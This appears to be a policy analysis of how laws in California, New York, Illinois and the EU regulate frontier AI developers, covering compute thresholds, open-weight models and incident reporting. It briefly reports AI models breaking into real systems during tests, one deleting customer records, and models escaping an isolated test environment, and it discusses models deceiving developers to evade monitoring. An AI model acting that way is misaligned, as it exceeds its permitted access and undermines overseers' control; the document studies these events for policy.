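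Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One of them supports an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Tolomia's *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use* (2026) reports that DoorDash came to the committees' attention partly because one of its founders had posted about the company's use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. They therefore have no contract that would let them demand test results or repairs, or that an American regulator could use to put pressure on the developer.

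The committees do not say how many companies do this, and three examples can't establish how common the practice is. They report that much of the use is hard to trace. A company can download a model, rename it and build it into a product that others buy without knowing where the model came from. The committees also have a political aim, since they compare these models with the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid to remove from American networks.

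Business adoption matters less for catastrophic risk than the committees' warning suggests. If an assistant gives an Airbnb guest bad advice, Airbnb is subject to American law, and the guest's complaint has little to do with how dangerous the model could be when used by others. The severe risk comes mainly from people who would download a model to attack someone, and business surveys don't cover them. The committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026 using a Chinese tool and a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running downloaded weights, DeepSeek could not have switched the model off.

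A government has few ways to put a duty on a foreign developer that needs nothing from it. Z.ai is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it but not what it may publish. Many of the committees' recommendations therefore address users. They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and create an "AI bill of materials", a record of the components in a product. The Chinese government has much more influence over these releases. According to the committees, it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and such a policy could lengthen the lag more than any American law.

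Domestic rules can have the same gap. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary scheme for checking the hacking abilities of frontier models covers certain private models but reportedly not open-weight ones. That omission is a choice, at least for American developers, because regulating them before they publish their weights would be as easy as regulating them before they sell access.

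### Which risks developers can control, and for how long

Some harms require a frontier model, but the set of such harms changes over time. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best private models. In a test of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading private models did so for 20 flaws on average. In July, the month before GLM-5.3 arrived, open-weight models had begun to threaten weak networks, but harder attacks still seemed to require a private model.

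| Risk | Could an older or open-weight model cause it? | What upstream control can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse of an unreleased model | Only the part of the harm that the new abilities don't add | Protection for as long as the model stays private |
| Break-ins during the developer's own tests | Yes, if another developer tests it carelessly | Prevention at each developer that the law covers |
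| Advanced hacking | Not in early 2026, but increasingly since GLM-5.3 | A delay of some months |
| Attacks on weak networks | Yes | Little, now that suitable weights are public |
| Fraudulent emails, errors in medical notes, biased hiring | Yes | Better models for the developer's own customers |

The table omits biological weapons because none of these estimates measures how far open-weight models lag in that field. UK AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities. The gap in biology could be longer, if developers filter what their models learn, or just as short. The omission matters because biological weapons are one of the main reasons people give for regulating developers.

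Restricting a private model can delay attacks, which helps if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses. Suppose a private model reveals a weakness in hospital software, and an open-weight model can exploit it six months later. If the software company releases a fix and every hospital installs it within five months, restricting the private model has prevented the attacks. If the hospitals need nine months, they are exposed for three. The restriction is therefore much more useful where fixes are installed quickly, and a law that made hospitals update their software sooner would increase its value.

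Even a quick fix can leave users exposed, because developers of open-source software often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which no AI developer can do for them.

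For hacking, the danger also depends on how good the defenders' tools are. An open-weight model six months behind the best models is less of a threat if defenders have already used a better one to find the same flaws. Upstream control could therefore remain useful at every new level of ability, because each restricted release gives defenders another head start. A head start helps less in biology, where remedies take longer.

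### Chip makers and cloud providers

Regulating companies earlier in the supply chain could reach some of the developers that a national law misses. The Institute for Law & AI treats chip makers and cloud providers as separate targets for legislation, and a few companies dominate the market for advanced chips. Restricting chips can slow down a developer whose government refuses to regulate it.

It does so only where computing power is the constraint. The estimates for Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 suggest that a follower can match an earlier model with a small fraction of the original compute, so a shortage of chips may stop a developer from leading but not from catching up. A shortage has even less effect on the use of existing models, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier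 within a year or less, after which a person who wants to misuse the ability doesn't need a data centre.

Cloud providers can identify the customer who is running a model and close the account, which neither chip makers nor the developers of open-weight models can do. For example, the provider that hosts Airbnb's Qwen models could in principle withdraw them, but Alibaba, which developed Qwen, could not. Cloud providers are also well placed to notice a large training run from their billing records.

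Cloud providers would struggle to notice a single attack. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such small spending would not stand out, so to find the attack a provider would have to monitor what all its customers do, including hospitals with confidential records. An attacker who expected this monitoring could move to a foreign provider or buy a computer. Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper must be able to reliably prevent misconduct is therefore easier to meet for a training run that needs thousands of chips than for one person using a finished model.

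Chip makers and cloud providers also don't control how a model behaves. They could not have trained Mythos 5 to stop when it encountered a real system, and they don't supervise a developer's tests unless the developer asks them to. Rules for these companies can limit who builds or runs large models, but they can't replace a developer's duties for its own models.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

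The most useful figure would be the time between a developer's model first gaining a dangerous ability and someone releasing an open-weight model with the same ability. Researchers would need to measure it separately for hacking, biology and the automation of AI research. Outsiders can date the open release, but only developers know when an internal model first passed a given test, so a law might have to make them record it. In biology, a lag of several years would make a strong case for concentrating on developers. If the lag were four months, governments would have to put more effort into screening DNA orders and preparing vaccines.

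Counting the developers whose models exceed a fixed level of ability, as well as those at the frontier, would show how fast the number of developers a regulator has to supervise is growing. The count should record where each company is based and whether it publishes its models' weights. If nearly all the growth is abroad, extending the law to more domestic developers will achieve little, and controls on chips or international agreements will matter more.

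Investigators could also record which model was involved in each serious incident, how old it was, and whether a freely available one would have worked as well. If most of the damage comes from old or open-weight models, rules for new private models address less of the problem than their advocates think. Investigators should count incidents in testing and internal use separately, and record how long the developer took to notice each one. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January incident, roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with private ones in hacking.

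Finally, researchers could compare the lag with the time defenders need. Software companies can measure how long their customers take to install a repair, and governments can do the same for power grids and hospitals. Where repairs regularly take longer than the lag, restricting the developer will not be enough, and the operators of those systems will also need duties.

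## Deciding which companies the law covers

A law that puts duties on developers must define which developers it covers. Universities, start-ups and hobbyists all train AI models, and few of those models could help anyone cause a disaster. Lawmakers therefore need a *trigger*, a fact about a model or a company that brings it under the law. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue, its spending on research, the model's results in tests, and a regulator's decision to designate it.

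### The thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this level or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than presumed. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

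California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher. Under California's SB 53, a company that has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same two figures for Illinois. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

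Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. It also states that no existing model has passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, which no longer appears to be true. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models that have passed it, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times that many operations.

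A developer can't necessarily avoid these laws by keeping its model private. The state definitions depend on training, so they can apply before anyone outside the company has the model. In Europe, the Act applies when a developer places a model on the market, but the European Commission interprets this to include some internal use, such as when the model is essential to a service the company sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is exempt.

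### The case against training compute

Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability, which is a proxy for the danger it poses. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often have to use proxies, but they think this one is poor and getting worse. No research shows that models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. Supporters of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that used this threshold, mostly defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

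In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

Such models also do better on many tasks when they have more time to answer. The computing power they use while answering, called *inference compute*, therefore adds capability that a count of training operations leaves out. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume this would be safer than running one large model.

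The o1-mini example is strong evidence against deciding model by model, but weaker evidence against using compute to identify companies, because OpenAI also trains very large models. A law could identify a developer by its largest model and then cover everything that developer builds. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this combination a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 only partly does this, because the safety framework it requires has to cover only the company's frontier models. A company that trained only models like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which kept up with Grok 4 on far less compute, would still escape both the European and the American threshold.

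It is also unclear what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several questions that a statute or regulator would have to answer:

- If one model writes the practice material for another, does the computing power used to write it count?
- If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computing power used to run it count as training?
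- If a covered model discovers a better training method, does the law also cover a smaller model trained with that method?

These questions matter more as developers shift training compute to later stages. They once spent about 99 per cent of it on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate practice material. Its total exceeds the American threshold only if generating the practice material counts, so the company has a reason to argue that it doesn't. The state laws expressly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but they do not mention practice material or failed runs.

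Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that different governments would give different answers, and this has already happened with *distillation*, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that, under the EU guidelines, a distilled model's compute total must include the compute of the original. The first version of New York's law covered models distilled from frontier models, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators removed this provision in March 2026. The same small model can therefore be classed as posing "systemic risk" in the EU without being a frontier model under New York's law.

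A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing power gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU reached this problem sooner because its threshold is lower. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, though it had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

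### Why lawmakers still use it

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges that compute is a proxy for a proxy, but argues that it has a large practical advantage because developers and regulators can measure it, and developers can estimate it before training starts. The paper adds that compute is hard to manipulate and tracks performance more closely than the number of weights or the amount of training data does.

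A company can estimate a model's training compute from a few figures before training begins. Suppose it has 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and expects to use 40 per cent of that capacity. Together the chips would perform 10^19 operations a second, reaching the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about 12 days and the American threshold in about 116. The company would know whether the law was likely to apply when it ordered the chips, before there was a model whose abilities anyone could test. An inspector could check the estimate against the number of chips and the length of the run.

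This is a strong argument if the law is meant to prevent theft and accidents during development, but it does not answer the objection that some dangerous models need little compute. SB 1047's drafters tried to solve that problem in the May 2024 version by also covering any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test and instead required that a covered model's training also cost more than $100 million, which excluded models that were cheaper to train.

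From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The Department cannot change the definitions itself. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

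### Revenue and research spending

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. A revenue threshold alone would also cover supermarkets and airlines, so the states combine it with one for training compute. A California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

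This trigger can miss a company that builds a powerful model before it sells anything. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer, but the heavier duties don't apply until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that New York's legislature originally counted what a company had spent on compute instead, because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. The final law uses revenue, as California's does.

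Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on research spending. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work on models trained on extensive and diverse data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. A well-funded start-up would be covered as soon as it planned to spend that much in the current year. They add that a law could instead count only spending on compute, or combine several triggers.

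They expect such a rule to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Regulators would also not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Instead, a company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies across all its systems, regardless of what it called them.

Spending can also be hard to measure. A developer may use the same chips for research at night and for customers during the day, and the same engineers may work on both. Its accountants would have to divide the cost, and a company near the $1 billion threshold would have a reason to assign more of it to customers. Outsiders can check chip counts more easily than this kind of bookkeeping. But a company that spends $8 billion a year could hardly disguise that as less than $1 billion, so the problem mainly affects companies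 near the threshold.

A company might also try to evade a spending rule by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Banking regulators, for example, look at who controls a group of companies, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. They add that a sudden reorganisation would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

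To keep a developer from avoiding the revenue threshold by splitting into smaller companies, the state laws add together the revenue of companies under common control. SB 53's compute test is less clear. It counts the computing power "the person" used, and the Act's definitions do not extend that term to affiliates. Suppose one subsidiary uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training and another uses the same amount for the second. The model's total is above the threshold, but neither subsidiary's share is. A court might still treat them as one developer. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes that easier, because its definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert".

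The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers with much smaller budgets, whom a spending rule would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier rules would still be necessary then, and they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. Their reply justifies rules for large companies but doesn't close the gap. SB 53 has a similar gap, which the California legislature acknowledges in the law itself by noting that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

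### Test results and designation

A law could avoid proxies by covering any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a definition of this kind. But somebody has to test the model first. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought it under the law. The law could require testing, but it would then need another rule for who has to test. Researchers also disagree about which test results should cause alarm, particularly for tendencies such as deception.

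Lawmakers must also decide whether to set a fixed standard or one that moves with the frontier. SB 1047's alternative test compared models with those of 2024, so it would have covered more companies each year. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones available, which keeps the number of companies covered manageable but may leave out a dangerous model that is behind the frontier.

Designation lets a regulator correct such mistakes. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. In the United States, a federal executive order leaves the director of the National Security Agency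 to define which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring.

A regulator can designate only models it knows about, and it may not learn of an efficient model from an obscure company until after release. Companies also find it harder to plan around a regulator's judgement than around a number. Designation therefore works better as a supplement to a numerical threshold than as a replacement for one.

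### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The EU also has to decide when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the legal provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens if the company's changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes they do if the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25.

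Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier doesn't know how many operations it took to train the original model and can't estimate the number, its limit is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. If a model with systemic risk took 3 × 10^26 operations, a modifier that knows this can use up to 10^26, while one that can't even estimate it can use only about 3.3 × 10^24, or one thirtieth as much.

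The test for whether a modifier becomes a provider does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the original developer's later work on the same model, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model. A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

The test exempts most fine-tuning, as the Commission intended, because very few companies will use close to a third of the original training compute. But the test measures only compute, and a company could remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third. The Commission could still find such a change significant, since the threshold is only a presumption, though its FAQ describes such cases as exceptional.

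The test appears not to have changed since 2025. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed many rules for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models in place. In July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the general-purpose threshold as 10^23 operations. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

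American law has no equivalent of the one-third test. The law firm Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them, because fine-tuning counts towards a model's total compute. But the definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much compute the company itself used, so a company that makes a small modification to someone else's very large model would probably not qualify.

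### Four cases

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, earns $10 billion a year and spends $5 billion on covered research. It then distils the model into a much smaller one, using another 10^24 operations. Suppose also that a start-up with $5 million in revenue downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^23, and that a bank with $20 billion in revenue uses another company's chatbot and trains no models.

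| Trigger | Large laboratory | Its small derived model | Start-up | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic risk, 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered, because the original's compute counts | Not covered: it used far less than a third of the original compute | Not covered |
| US states, 10^26 operations | Covered | Probably not a frontier model, though its developer is covered | Not covered | Not covered |
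| Revenue above $500 million, used alone | Covered | Covered through the company | Not covered | Covered |
| $1 billion a year on covered research | Covered | Covered through the company | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous ability found in tests | Covered if found | Covered if found | Covered if found in the modified model | Not covered, if the rule binds developers |
| Designation by the European Commission | Unnecessary: already above the threshold | Unnecessary: already above the threshold | Possible only if the start-up counts as a provider | Not covered |

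The bank's result is the most consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers in New York. Customers treated unfairly by the bank's chatbot will need protection from a different law.

The small derived model shows why it matters whether duties attach to companies or to models. It may be as good at hacking as the laboratory's older large models, yet the American compute test would probably leave it out. A legislature could correct this by covering all the models of any company that exceeds either the compute threshold or a spending threshold. Some efficient developers would still stay below both thresholds, so a regulator would need the power to designate them as covered.

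The start-up is a harder case. Only a test of the modified model would reliably show whether it had become dangerous, but requiring one from everyone who fine-tunes a model would burden the harmless projects GovAI wants to spare. For open-weight models, the remaining option is GovAI's other proposal, which would require the original developer to plan for modifications before publishing the weights.

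## What existing laws require of frontier developers

California's SB 1047 of 2024 was the first American bill regulating frontier developers to pass a legislature. It was stricter than any state law enacted since, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### The bill that failed

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and a way to shut down every copy they controlled. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, a court could have fined the developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to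 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

The bill placed duties on providers of computing power and auditors as well as developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the American think tank CSIS. A cloud company would have had to check the identity of any customer who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

Much of the industry opposed SB 1047, but Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing it. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. These are arguments for regulating uses, and they fit poorly with his signing of SB 53 a year later. SB 53 has the same compute threshold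 and reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues, so it concentrates even more on the biggest developers, and differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring much less of them.

SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, no ban on dangerous releases and no rules for cloud companies. According to CSIS, the newer bills in Illinois, Michigan and New York also leave out the shutdown duty. California's legislators added compulsory outside assessment to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's legislators dropped it after fierce opposition, but Illinois enacted it. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones, which mirrored what companies were already doing, became law.

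### The duties compared

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Newsom called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and two states have since copied most of it.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also points to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

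Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. A Code of Practice explains in more detail how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

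| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; yearly review | Public and "in detail"; yearly review | Public; yearly review and outside audit | Goes to the AI Office |
| Report on each new model | Public, by the day of release | Public, by the day of release | Public, by the day of release | Goes to the AI Office before release |
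| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No section on them | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No retaliation, under the Code; AI Office reporting tool |
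| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, with the state emergency agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |

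The state laws give smaller frontier developers lighter duties. Any frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and must report serious incidents. Only large developers need a safety framework, and only they face the fines in the three laws. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would therefore have several duties but could not be fined under these laws for ignoring them.

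Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including unreleased ones. This requirement responds to the argument that danger can begin before deployment. The public does not see the summaries. In California a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York the new office must agree to it.

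New York's office has other powers that California's officials lack. It can write further rules on reporting and publication without new legislation. A large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners and pay a share of the office's costs before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. Illinois has a similar filing requirement and fee.

### Holding a company to its own rules

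A safety framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, what it does about those abilities, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages internal use. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

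Developers set their own tests and pass marks, and the law then requires them to follow these. For example, a developer's framework might promise that any model able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen will go only to vetted laboratories until outside experts have checked its safeguards.

1. The company publishes this promise on its website.
2. It trains a model and runs the test described in the framework.
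3. On or before the day of release, it publishes a summary of the test, the result and the part that outsiders played.
4. If the model was able to help a novice and the company sold it to everyone anyway, the Attorney General can sue the company for breaking its own framework.
5. If the company claimed to have run a test that it had skipped, the false statement is a separate violation.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, called this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Since developers hold much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

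The approach gives companies a reason to make few specific commitments, because the Attorney General can enforce each one and vague commitments are hard to break. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such models. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording of the framework, which OpenAI had written itself, was ambiguous.

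SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The 30 days run from the change, so a company could weaken a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new rule three weeks later. A court might hold the company to the version on its website when it released the model, but the statute does not settle this.

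Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, meaning regardless of what its competitors did, according to The Next Web's November report on a public statement criticising the company. California's SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent this. The promise was in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which is separate from the compliance framework it published for the California law in December 2025, so the state may never have been able to enforce it. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons.

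SB 53 lets a developer lower the standard it is held to, which weakens one of the better arguments for modest rules. In Laufer and colleagues' game, even a minimum standard no higher than existing practice could stop a developer from cutting back, but only because the developer could not lower that standard.

Freezing frameworks altogether would have drawbacks, because tests go out of date quickly and a company that could never withdraw a promise would make fewer of them. A legislature could instead require companies to publish any change that weakens a safeguard, say, 60 days before it takes effect. Officials and the public would then have time to object before the company released a model under the weaker safeguard.

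Ziosi and colleagues reply more broadly that SB 53 is a first step, meant to produce evidence for later laws. When a developer abandons a commitment, legislators can read its reasons and decide whether to make the commitment compulsory for everyone. Anthropic's change gives this argument only limited support. Critics learned of the change and used it against the company, but Anthropic might well have announced it without any law.

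Some of the Carnegie report's contributors have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group behind the original California report and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is now at OpenAI, and another contributor works for the California office that receives incident reports. Even so, the report acknowledges gaps and recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own improvement.

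### Which incidents a developer must report

The gap in incident reporting is wider than the deadlines suggest. A developer that discovers a reportable incident on 1 March has until 16 March to tell California, and about three days to tell New York or Illinois once those laws are in force. But all three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and few events meet it:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
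- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. Theft is one of the main reasons for regulating developers, and a state would want to know about it before the thief used the model.

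The break-ins during testing in 2026 also fit the definition poorly. Models entered real companies' systems, and one deleted customer records, but nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. Deception is the only remaining ground, and Anthropic's September assessment found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. OpenAI's case is closer to deception, since its models escaped an isolated test environment, but a lawyer could argue that escaping through a software flaw is different from deceiving the developer. These events were among the clearest warnings of the year, but the state laws may not have required developers to report any of them.

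The European rules on reporting incidents are broader. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

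These deadlines start only when the developer notices the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, so California's 15 days would have started in August. SB 53 addresses this delay indirectly by requiring a company's framework to describe how the company identifies incidents. If Anthropic had promised in its framework to check its test records every week and had not done so, the state could have pursued it for breaking that promise.

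California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish or silence employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the employee each month what they have done in response. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found a stolen copy of the weights would have to rely on general employment law.

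California gives the protected employees two advantages in court that the Illinois act does not. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, they win unless the company proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

### How much a violation costs

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in more than California's maximum fine of $1 million every hour. If finishing a promised safety test delayed a new model expected to earn $5 million a day, each day of delay would cost the developer five times the maximum fine for skipping the test.

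This understates the deterrent somewhat. The Attorney General might find several violations in one release, and a lawsuit by the state would damage the company's reputation with customers and investors. A broken promise could also help people who sue for negligence, because a framework is a public record of precautions the company considered appropriate. New York and Illinois specify that a violation does not in itself give anyone the right to sue, but all three states leave existing legal duties and remedies in place.

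The EU's maximum fine for the same laboratory would be $300 million, which few companies could treat as a routine expense. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it, and losing the European market could cost the developer more than any fine.

### Where European law goes further

The AI Act also differs from the state laws in what it requires. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, protect them against theft and attack, and reduce the risks they find. The Act itself imposes the duty to reduce risk, regardless of what a company has promised, so a developer that weakened its framework could still break the law by failing to reduce a serious risk.

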